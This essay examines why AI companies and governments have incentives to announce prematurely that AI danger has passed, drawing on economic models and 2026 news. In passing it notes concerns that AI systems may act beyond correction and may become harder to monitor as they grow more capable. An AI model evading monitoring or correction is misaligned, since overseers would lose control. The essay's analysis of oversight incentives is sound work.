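# Commercial and political incentives to announce that AI danger has passed

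## What is an all-clear about AI danger, and has anyone given one?

An all-clear about AI danger is a public claim that the danger from advanced artificial intelligence is over, is under control or was never real, offered as a reason to relax restraints. The name comes from the siren signal that ended an air-raid alert. A restraint is any rule, pause, test or delay that exists because of the danger and would lapse without it. Some restraints are laws, but many are promises that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have made about their own conduct.

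AI danger usually means either that people may use AI systems to do great harm, such as by building biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, or that the systems may act in ways nobody can correct. The likelihood of the second is disputed, but those who worry about it include senior people at AI companies. Evan Hubinger leads work at the developer Anthropic on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government for international safeguards that would let countries slow automated AI research together.

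### The acute risk period

Judging an all-clear requires some idea of when the danger would be over. Writers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects) call the dangerous stretch the acute risk period. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the phrase in a December 2017 fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2017). No earlier written use has turned up, though the phrase may well be older.

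MIRI argued that because nobody yet knows what a good long-run future looks like, humanity needs a stable period to build up knowledge and judgement before it makes irreversible choices. That stability requires an end to the acute risk period, because people who face a serious chance of catastrophe within a few decades will make those choices in a hurry, and MIRI expected hurried choices to go very badly. Ending the acute risk period would take some technology that reduces the risk. MIRI thought the most likely way to get one in time was through artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with broad, human-like abilities. The developers would need to limit the system to a small set of science and engineering tasks, understand how it solved them, and have a large enough lead over competitors to spend time on safety. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions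 it set.

Here, the acute risk period means the time during which advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe because adequate protection is not yet in place. *Acute Risk Period*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it more broadly as the part of human history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilization, by nuclear war as well as by AI. Under that definition, the period lasts until humanity has spread so far that no single act could destroy everyone, which could take a very long time. The narrower definition is more useful for judging claims about AI.

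Under this definition, the acute risk period ends when protection exists. Several quiet years would not end it, since they could easily occur deep inside the period. One can accept this definition and still reject MIRI's view that AGI is the most likely way out.

### Three claims and three scopes

People who say that AI is nothing to fear may be making different claims. One is that the danger never existed. President Trump said so in September 2026, when he told a conference audience that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). If he is right, every restraint was a mistake from the start and companies' safety work is irrelevant.

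A speaker can instead claim that the danger was real and has passed, meaning that the acute risk period is over. This is the hardest of the claims to support, because the speaker has to name what changed and show that the new protection will hold against systems nobody has built yet.

The claim that the danger is under control is weaker. It means that the hazard still exists but safeguards contain it, so it gives no reason to drop those safeguards. It can justify ending a temporary measure, such as a pause meant to last until the safeguards were ready.

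Each of these claims can be broad or narrow. A developer may be speaking only of one model or one training run. A commentator may dismiss one kind of hazard but not others, as in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay of November 2026. Its two writers, who disclaim any special expertise in AI, doubt that AI systems will act on motives of their own but accept that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with them. Other claims may cover AI as a whole. Narrow claims are far easier to support, but they go out of date quickly. OpenAI warned in September 2026 that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, so good evidence about one model does not necessarily apply to its successor.

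Three recent statements show how the sorting works:

- In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI named in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", which is a claim that the danger was never real, limited in its argument to one hazard: a single model that improves itself far beyond all others.
- President Trump's "It's going to be fine" of September 2026, which came with an assurance that there would always be something to stop the machines, is a claim that AI as a whole is under control.
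- OpenAI's resumption of frontier training in October 2026, after tests in which it found and repaired security weaknesses according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, rested on a claim that one company's training runs were under control.

None of the three statements is a clear claim that the danger was real and has passed. The full text of the Sacks post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted, is mostly about rival models clustering at similar levels of performance. That is relevant to whether one model will leave the rest behind, but has little bearing on whether somebody will use a model to make a weapon. The post's opening line has no such limit, though Sacks did add that the situation "could change". OpenAI's case is unclear for a different reason, because its restraint ended before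 the public heard why. The company restarted training on 1 October and disclosed it on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

### What changes when people believe it

The consequences of an all-clear depend on its scope. In August 2026 OpenAI was keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it trained at a smaller scale to check how its models behaved. An all-clear for that run would have let one company start it. If developers and regulators came to accept that AI gives no real help to makers of biological weapons, developers across the industry would have no reason to test for such help. An all-clear for AI as a whole would remove the grounds for every restraint on all developers, including careless ones.

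An all-clear can matter a good deal even in a country with few AI rules to relax, because it would also weaken the case for new ones. The Los Angeles Times describes the Frontier Act, a US bill with support from both parties that would place independent government auditors inside AI companies and create a federal "kill switch" for emergencies. A legislator who thinks the danger is a hoax has little reason to vote for such a bill.

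The actors freed by an all-clear benefit early, because they can train, sell or deploy AI sooner. If the all-clear is false, the harm can fall on everyone, including people in countries that had no part in the decision. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why this split leads actors to take too much risk. An actor deciding whether to deploy a very powerful system compares the risk of deploying it with the risk it already faces. A government can perish in ways that humanity would survive, so it already faces more risk than humanity does and will rationally accept a more dangerous system than would be best for humanity. A government under threat of nuclear war will accept an even more dangerous one.

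Publicly spreading a safety technique can therefore raise the total risk, which the analysis calls a risk compensation effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity does best if nobody deploys a system with more than a 5% chance of causing extinction, but a threatened government would deploy at anything below 20%. If the risk is 30%, the government holds back. If a new technique cuts the risk to 10%, the government deploys, and everyone faces a 10% risk that they didn't face before. A false all-clear is worse because it lowers only the government's estimate of the risk. The government deploys believing the risk is 10% when it is still 30%.

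Keeping restraints after the danger has passed is also a mistake, and it deprives people of any benefits the delayed systems would have brought. But a government that discovers this mistake can correct it by lifting the restraints. Lifting them too early may be impossible to correct, at least if it leads to the worst outcomes that writers on the subject have in mind.

### Relaxing a rule for other reasons

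A company has not given an all-clear if it drops a test because it costs too much but still believes AI is dangerous. The same is true of a government that still believes in the danger but refuses to adopt a rule because a rival country has none.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on tracking catastrophic risks from its models, in April 2025. *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, a Romanian report from TechRider.ro that draws on Fortune, describes two of the changes. OpenAI left open the possibility of releasing a model that it rated a critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. This is not an all-clear, because it applies to models that OpenAI itself still considers dangerous. OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade and manipulate, and said it would rely on usage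 rules and monitoring after release. It is less clear whether this second change is an all-clear. OpenAI might have judged that the hazard is small, or only that testing before release is the wrong tool. One unnamed safety researcher in the report found the change reasonable because disinformation risks are hard to assess in advance.

Politicians often argue both that AI's dangers are manageable and that regulation would put their country behind its rivals. In November 2026 an interviewer asked President Trump whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. The Indian Express, in *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, reports that he called the dangers manageable, said he did not mind guardrails, and objected to regulations that would leave the country in second place. Only the remark about manageable dangers belongs to an all-clear, while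 the one about second place is an argument from competition. Evidence that AI is dangerous counts against the first but not the second, because someone could think the danger grave and still think that losing to China would be worse. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the speaker would still want the rule gone after conceding the danger.

### Has anyone declared AI danger over?

No government or frontier developer appears to have formally declared that AI danger as a whole is over. A formal declaration is one that an institution issues in its own name after deliberation, so a president's answer to a reporter would not count. News searches covering October to early December 2026 found no such declaration, and one would have been hard to miss.

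The US president has come closest to giving an all-clear. In September he told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). His more recent remarks point away from a full all-clear. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen in November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had bad elements that needed careful management, and he opposed robust regulation (Hindustan Times, *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*). Other governments have not gone as far as he has. The European Union called for global rules in the same week as his September remarks (Constantin, 2026).

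AI developers have mostly warned that the danger remains. OpenAI wrote in September that it could not assume progress in safety would keep pace, and that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Hubinger said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

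Because there is no full all-clear about AI whose outcome anyone could study, the evidence on how incentives might distort one is indirect. It comes from partial cases like the three above, from theory about how people report what they know when they have something to gain, and from other dangers that interested parties declared over. The partial cases are too recent for anyone to know how they will turn out, and theory is better at predicting the direction of an incentive's effect than its size. Other dangers have a longer record, but people generally survived the mistakes and learned from them, which may not be possible with the worst AI catastrophes.

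Much of this evidence concerns interested announcers, meaning people or bodies that gain if others believe their all-clear, whether or not it is true. A developer with a training run on hold is one if it can restart the run once the right people believe the run is safe. An insurer that would have to pay for any damage is not an interested announcer, because a false all-clear would ruin it.

A speaker with an incentive to make such a claim may still be right. The developer would also want to restart the run, and would say it was safe, if it really were safe. Nor does an incentive prove dishonesty, because a speaker can gain from a claim and sincerely believe it, even if it is wrong. Sacks worked for a government that wanted to win the AI race, and his post openly described competition among American companies as a help in winning it. But nothing in the post suggests he doubted that the leading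 models had reached similar levels, and anyone can check that claim against test results without knowing who employed him. The incentive does make the announcement alone weaker evidence, because a speaker who gains from it might have made it whether or not it was true.

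## What can be learned from an all-clear given by someone who gains from it?

An all-clear from someone who gains from it is still evidence that the danger has passed. The more likely they would be to give it while the danger remained, the weaker the evidence.

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A listener multiplies the odds they gave the claim before hearing the evidence by this ratio. Suppose a listener thinks it 50% likely that the danger has passed, which is odds of 1 to 1. An assessor who gains nothing either way gives the all-clear in 90% of cases where the danger has passed and in 10% of cases where it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds become 9 to 1 and the listener's belief rises to 90%.

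An announcer who gains from an all-clear gives one more readily. If they give it in 98% of safe cases and 70% of unsafe ones, it is only 1.4 times as likely in a safe case as in an unsafe one. A listener who thought safety was 50% likely would then raise that to about 58%.

These rates are invented. Nobody has measured them for AI developers or governments, which would take a long record of all-clears that later proved true or false. The result depends mostly on how often the interested announcer gives an all-clear when the danger remains. If this happened in 40% of unsafe cases, belief that the danger had passed would rise to 71%, and if it happened in 90% of them, to 52%. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) uses the term neutral news for an announcement that would be the same whatever the truth, and such an announcement leaves every listener's belief unchanged.

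### Statements against interest

A refusal to give the all-clear is more informative when it comes from the interested announcer than from the impartial assessor. The interested announcer refuses in 2% of safe cases and 30% of unsafe ones, so its refusal lowers the listener's belief that the system is safe from 50% to about 6%. A refusal from the impartial assessor would lower it only to 10%.

| Speaker | All-clear if safe | All-clear if unsafe | Belief after an all-clear | Belief after a refusal |
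|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial assessor | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Interested announcer | 98% | 70% | 58% | 6% |

An interested announcer's refusal to give the all-clear is a statement against interest, meaning a claim that leaves the speaker worse off if people believe it. The refusal is more informative than the all-clear because it is rarer. In this example, the announcer gives the all-clear 84% of the time, so listeners expect it and learn little from it. When the announcer refuses, the other 16% of the time, listeners learn that something was bad enough to outweigh the announcer's reasons to give it.

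Listeners can learn from an announcer's silence only if they know the announcer has looked into the question, because a company that has not finished its tests will also be silent. They can learn from a statement against interest only if making it harms the announcer. OpenAI's warning in September 2026 that it could not assume safety progress would keep pace meets this condition to the extent that it put off customers or invited regulation. Rivals who suspect such warnings are strategic will give it less weight.

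### When anyone can declare the danger over

Various companies, governments or research groups could give an all-clear about AI. If ten impartial assessors work independently, each with the error rates in the table, then each has a 90% chance of correctly withholding the all-clear when the danger has not passed. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one gives a wrong all-clear in about 65% of unsafe cases. In safe cases, at least one is almost certain to give a correct one. A listener who hears only that someone has declared the danger over should raise the probability that it is over from 50% to about 61%, hardly more than a single interested announcer would justify.

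A listener who counts how many of the ten give the all-clear does much better. If six give it and four withhold it, the listener should be nearly 99% confident that the danger has passed. If only one gives it, the danger is almost certainly still there. But silence may not make news, so the public can easily hear that one declaration and never learn that the other nine withheld theirs.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses a closely related problem. The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Each estimates the action's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same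 formula that gives the 65% above. In one of the paper's examples, the action's harm equals the typical size of an error, and that chance reaches about half with four people.

Everyone in the model is unselfish and unbiased, but the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and the most optimistic estimate is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, called the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it and pay too much. One historical case from Bostrom and colleagues includes a small all-clear. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who reportedly said in 1859 that "a few rabbits could do little harm". The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

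The more people who can announce an all-clear, the more likely it is that at least one will do so wrongly, and self-interest makes this worse. If ten interested announcers each independently give a wrong all-clear in 70% of unsafe cases, at least one will do so in more than 99.99% of them. The listener therefore learns almost nothing from hearing that someone has declared the danger over.

The unilateralist's curse applies most directly when one all-clear is enough to lift a restraint, as when a company ends its own pause. It applies less to a law that only a legislature can repeal, because one optimist cannot do so alone. For people who can act alone, Bostrom and colleagues recommend more caution as the group grows. Each person should assume that their own estimate of the action's value is the highest in the group, and revise it accordingly. A company about to give the first all-clear would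 have to ask why nobody else had given one.

Requiring unanimity creates the opposite error. If a restraint stays until all ten impartial assessors give the all-clear, and each independently withholds it in 10% of safe cases, the restraint will outlast the danger about 65% of the time.

Another objection is that, historically, people who acted alone have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, cites this concession as a reason to reject their advice. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount. The objection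 shows that a lone announcer is not always wrong, but it is less reassuring about an action that could kill everyone, since no historical record could include such a failure.

### When the announcers are not independent

The 65% figure depends on the ten assessors making mistakes independently. AI developers read the same research, use similar tests and hire each other's staff, so their mistakes probably overlap. If the ten assessors shared every mistake, at least one wrong all-clear would occur in only 10% of unsafe cases, but an all-clear from all ten would be no stronger evidence than an all-clear from one.

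Even partial overlap between assessors can remove most of the value of their agreement. Suppose the ten assessors share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. They will all give a wrong all-clear in about 5% of unsafe cases, and a unanimous all-clear will raise belief in safety from 50% to about 93%, compared with 90% for one assessor's all-clear. If all ten always judged independently, unanimity would leave practically no doubt.

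Bostrom and colleagues suggest majority voting as one way to counter the unilateralist's curse, but they note that it reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. Companies that would all profit from the same all-clear are likely to err in the same direction, so a vote among them would not correct the error.

### Claims that nobody can check

The first example assumed that something stops the interested announcer from giving a wrong all-clear in 30% of unsafe cases. It is hard to see what would do so if the announcer loses nothing by making the claim and nobody can check it. Economists call such claims cheap talk.

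How much a listener can learn from cheap talk depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's. If they coincide, the speaker can reveal everything and be believed. *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, describes the speaker's words as no more useful to the listener than babbling when their interests are directly opposed. Much the same is true of a company that wants a restraint lifted whether or not the danger has passed, if the regulator can only keep the restraint or lift it. The company would say whatever would get the restraint lifted, true or not, so a rational regulator ignores what it says.

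*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a speaker's and a listener's interests partly align, the speaker can convey which broad range the truth falls in, but nothing finer. The ranges become more informative as the two sides' interests get closer.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the danger can be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. A regulator wants restraints exactly as strict as the danger, and a company wants them 0.1 looser. If the regulator believed exact figures, the company would understate every danger by 0.1, so the regulator can't believe them. But the company can credibly say "low" when the danger is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. The regulator responds to "low" with restraints of 0.35, the middle of that range, and to "high" with 0.85. A company facing a danger of exactly 0.7 would like restraints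 of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching from "low" to "high" at any other level. If the company wanted restraints only 0.05 looser, it could credibly use three grades of danger. If it wanted them at least 0.25 looser, nothing it said would be informative.

In this example, "low" covers 70% of the possible range and "high" only 30%, so the regulator can estimate the danger more precisely from a warning than from a reassurance. This is a second reason to pay attention to statements against interest.

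Speakers usually risk something by lying. A company that gives a false all-clear, for example, may face lawsuits or lose its reputation if people find out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) treats claims that speakers can invent freely and claims that listeners can verify as two ends of a continuum, and studies speakers who lose something by lying. Such losses might explain why an announcer who would gain from an all-clear would sometimes refuse to give a false one. They are a weaker deterrent if the announcer expects to escape them, for instance because nobody could trace a later disaster to its claim.

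An official assessor does not fully solve the problem if the announcer might control it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies reports that are sometimes honest and sometimes dictated by a leader, when readers cannot tell which kind they are reading. If a company secretly replaced the verdict of the impartial assessor from the first example with an all-clear two-thirds of the time, the public would see an all-clear in 97% of safe cases and 70% of unsafe ones. These are almost the same rates as for the interested announcer, and an all-clear should raise the public's estimate that the case is safe from 50% to 58%.

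### When silence is bad news

A company that cannot lie about its test results can still leave the bad ones out. Under some conditions this will not help it, because people will take the omission as a sign of bad results. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument using the example of an apple seller.

A seller has a box that could hold up to 100 apples and knows how many are inside. Any label must be true, but it can be vague. Suppose the label reads "at least six apples". If there were seven, the seller could have written "at least seven" and charged more, so the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. By the same reasoning, the buyer infers that a box with no label is empty. Sellers know this, so everyone with at least one apple discloses the exact number. Economists call this unravelling.

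If it worked for AI, a regulator could take any missing safety result as a bad one, and developers would publish everything. Milgrom reached the same conclusion for an interested party facing a decision-maker, and named a regulated firm facing its regulator as one such case. But the argument needs conditions that AI developers often don't meet:

- The speaker must not be able to lie, and checking its statements must cost little. A count of apples satisfies this, while a claim that a model would never deceive its users does not.
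- Listeners must know that the speaker has the information. A developer that never tested whether its model helps people make biological weapons is silent for a different reason from one that tested and got a bad result, and outsiders may not be able to tell them apart. This gives a developer a reason not to run the test.
- Listeners must also be able to tell when something is missing, and must then assume the worst about it.

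Milgrom showed that when listeners can take in only a few results, the speaker reports the most favourable ones, and a rational listener assumes that every other result is no better than the worst one reported. But a listener who doesn't know how many tests were run can be misled. Suppose an unsafe model passes any single test half the time. It would pass five tests out of five only 3% of the time, so five passes would be impressive if only five tests were run. But if the developer ran twenty tests, an unsafe model would pass at least five of them more than 99% of the time, and the developer could publish those five without saying anything false.

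Unravelling is also less complete in practice than in theory. One of the main questions in Dranove and Jin's (2010) survey, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, is why sellers do not disclose everything voluntarily. Part of the answer may be that listeners are too trusting. In the experiment in Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, a sender with private information could reveal it to a receiver or stay silent. If unravelling had worked, senders would have revealed almost everything, but they withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average they expected correctly. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. People get no such practice with an all-clear about catastrophic AI risk, since they may have only one chance to find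 out that they were too trusting. The experiment was a simple game with ordinary players, though, and professional regulators might do better.

### When the announcer designs the test

An announcer who can neither lie nor hide results may still sway the decision by choosing the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate and must report the full outcome to a judge. The same reasoning applies to a company and a regulator.

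Suppose the company and the regulator both think it 30% likely that the danger has passed, and the regulator will relax a restraint once its belief reaches 50%. With no test, the regulator never relaxes the restraint. With a perfectly accurate test, it does so 30% of the time. The company can raise that figure with a more lenient test, which passes every safe case and three in seven unsafe ones. Out of 100 cases, all 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A pass then means a 50% chance of safety, which is just enough for the regulator to relax the restraint. It does so 60% of the time and is wrong in half of those cases.

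The regulator knows how the company designed the test and why, and it acts on the correct probability. But the test does not make its decisions more accurate. If it ignored the test and always kept the restraint, it would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the test, it is right about the 40 that fail and 30 of the 60 that pass, which is also 70.

A stricter regulator forces the company to design a better test. If the regulator will relax the restraint only when it is 95% confident of safety, the company needs a test that passes fewer than 2 of the 70 unsafe cases. The regulator then relaxes the restraint about 32% of the time and is wrong in one in twenty of those cases. The company would have preferred 60%, but 32% is still better for it than no test. In general, the company's best chance of getting the restraint relaxed is the regulator's starting belief divided by the required belief.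 A 95% requirement suits a regulator that thinks wrongly relaxing a restraint is 19 times as bad as needlessly keeping one, which seems a modest ratio if the error could be a global catastrophe.

In both versions no safe system fails the test, because a company gains nothing by designing a test that safe systems might fail. A failure therefore proves that the danger is still there. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that when the best test for the announcer leads to the decision it likes least, the listener can be certain that the decision is right.

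The model assumes that the regulator knows which test the company chose and learns its true result. This is a reasonable approximation for drug trials, because companies must submit the trial design to the US Food and Drug Administration before they collect any data. It is a poor approximation for a developer that tests in private and decides afterwards what to publish. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the announcer could not gain more from any weaker form of communication, so a regulator that reasons perfectly would relax at most 60% of the time. A regulator that puts too much trust in passing results could relax more often, just as many players trusted silence too much in the experiment by Jin and colleagues.

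### Is it a fallacy to discount a speaker for self-interest?

A company might object that this reasoning is an ad hominem fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of who makes it. The objection would be right against someone who concludes that AI must be dangerous because a company that profits from it says it is safe. But in the first example, an all-clear from an announcer who gained from it still raised the listener's belief that the danger had passed, though only from 50% to 58%.

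When the speaker's word is the only evidence, its value depends on how reliable the speaker is, which is why courts and employers ask whether a witness or a referee has something to gain. However, when others can check an argument or a dataset, the truth of its premises and the accuracy of its calculations don't depend on who published it, so a critic has to find an error and cannot simply point to the author's salary. Grossman contrasts a diamond seller who states a stone's weight, which anyone with a scale can check, with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world.

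Many all-clears combine evidence with testimony. A developer may publish real test results and add its own assurance that it ran no other important tests. Outsiders should judge the results on their merits, but give the assurance less weight because it is testimony. Checking the evidence can also be too difficult for most people. Grossman points out that a doctor might need to give a patient something like four years of medical training to explain the doctor's own contribution to the study of ulcers. Most people who hear a technical argument that AI danger has passed will be in the patient's position and will have to rely on someone else who has checked it, so that person's interests matter too.

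## What do AI companies gain from an early all-clear?

Every month that a restraint lasts, an AI company misses sales, can't fully use its computers and loses ground to rivals. An all-clear ends these losses if it persuades whoever can lift the restraint to do so.

### Earlier release and idle computers

The most direct gain is time on the market. A new model sells well until a rival releases a better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would earn $1 billion a month in profit and that a rival will overtake it in a year. Releasing it today would earn $12 billion. A three-month delay for safety work would cut that to $9 billion, because the rival's model arrives on the same day either way.

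Actual sales are large enough to make such sums plausible. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $5.6 billion a month, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). PYMNTS puts OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) near $50 billion, while Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported almost $70 billion in September. Most of this money would keep coming in during a pause in training, because existing models would stay on sale. The pause would cost only the extra revenue from the next model, and companies do not publish that figure.

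Computing capacity is expensive even when it sits idle. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $518 billion on infrastructure, nearly eight years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. PYMNTS reports that the company took in $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing that quarter, which implies a computing bill of about $9.9 billion, or $107 million a day. If a safety restriction left a fifth of that capacity idle, the company would waste more than $21 million a day.

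The actual loss is usually smaller, because a company can move its machines to other work. During its pause in August 2026, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations. But the commitments add another pressure. Anthropic has signed contracts on the assumption of rapid growth, and its revenue target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion, nearly three times its current rate. If it held back for long, its sales might not cover its bills. Its managers could find a delay harder to afford than before they signed, even if they were just as worried about AI.

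### Rivals, investors and staff

Positions in this market change within months. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's. Nine months later Anthropic had closed most or all of the gap, depending on which estimate of OpenAI's revenue is right. A company that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up. It therefore gains most from an all-clear that covers only its own models. An all-clear for the whole industry would still cut its costs, but it would also free its rivals.

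Investors can reward an all-clear before the company releases anything. They valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, mostly for revenue it had yet to earn, and a restraint with no end date makes that revenue less certain. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that restraints will halve a company's future revenue. If the company's value is proportional to the revenue they expect, convincing them that the danger has passed would raise its value by about 5%, or about $50 billion for a company worth $1 trillion.

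Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, analysts might judge Anthropic too slow and too cautious, even if it had made the right decision. SAN also acknowledges that investors might pay a premium for a company they consider safe. That premium would reward caution only if investors could distinguish companies that were cautious from those that merely sounded cautious. If they couldn't, the premium would give companies another reason to announce that everything was under control.

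An early all-clear could make it easier or harder for a company to hire and keep staff. Engineers like to see their work released, and many hold shares that rise with the company's value. Some who would refuse to build something dangerous might join once they believed the danger had passed. But current staff often push for caution. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to a political network that wants light regulation, then dropped plans to give the same again after heavy protest from OpenAI employees. Employees like these might leave if they thought an all-clear was premature. They also know more than outsiders about whether the danger has passed, so a company has to consider what they might say in public.

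### Lighter regulation

Rules cost money to follow and can delay a release while outsiders inspect the model. In the United States, most of the rules at stake have not yet passed. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, and the American Action Forum, a think tank, classes about half of them as attempts to reduce harm. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, cites that count alongside the industry's lobbying.

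POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025.

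These sums are tiny next to the revenue at stake. Anthropic's $2.11 million comes to about one dollar for every $8,000 it took in that quarter. A company would pay that much for a small chance of a slightly more favourable law, so its lobbying total is a poor guide to how much regulation would cost it. The total also doesn't show whether a company wants more or less oversight, and POGO notes that some of the companies favour more.

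Political donors from the AI industry split openly over regulation in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may spend without limit on campaigns), wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its founders promised a large budget, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

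| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The totals come from NDTV Profit. Stan gives a lower combined figure of $79 million, from a tracker that counts only House and Senate races. The success rates are hard to compare because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law. He lost, but his winning opponent had also campaigned on AI safety.

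OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. An all-clear that voters believed might achieve some of what the spending did not. But reassurance about catastrophe would not address many voters' anger about data centres and jobs. Companies can also block regulation without public support, because an AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out.

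### Why a company's best date comes too early

A company could weigh these gains carefully against the danger and still declare the all-clear far too early for everyone else, because it cannot lose more than it has. A company is judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court might order, so any harm beyond its total assets costs it nothing extra. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed that such a company has too little reason to take care or buy liability insurance, and too much reason to engage in risky activity.

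To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a firm worth $1 trillion, about what investors think Anthropic is worth, can release a model now or wait six months. Releasing now gains it $6 billion but brings a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that does $50 trillion in harm. Waiting would remove the risk. The catastrophe would wipe out the firm's entire value, so its expected loss from releasing now is 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion, which is $1 billion less than it gains. The expected loss to society is 0.5% of $50 trillion, or $250 billion.

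The firm would release at any risk below 0.6%, the point at which its expected loss equals its gain. If the firm's $6 billion were the only benefit of an early release, society would want it to wait at any risk above 0.012%. A firm that puts the risk at 0.3% can therefore sincerely call the risk acceptable, even though its threshold is fifty times higher than the one its listeners would choose.

Waiting rarely eliminates a risk, so it helps to ask how long each side would want to wait if the risk halved every six months.

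| Months of waiting | Risk of catastrophe | Firm's expected loss | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | $5 billion | $250 billion |
| 6 | 0.25% | $2.5 billion | $125 billion |
| 12 | 0.125% | $1.3 billion | $63 billion |
| 18 | 0.063% | $0.6 billion | $31 billion |
| 24 | 0.031% | $0.3 billion | $16 billion |
| 30 | 0.016% | $0.2 billion | $8 billion |
| 36 | 0.008% | $0.1 billion | $4 billion |

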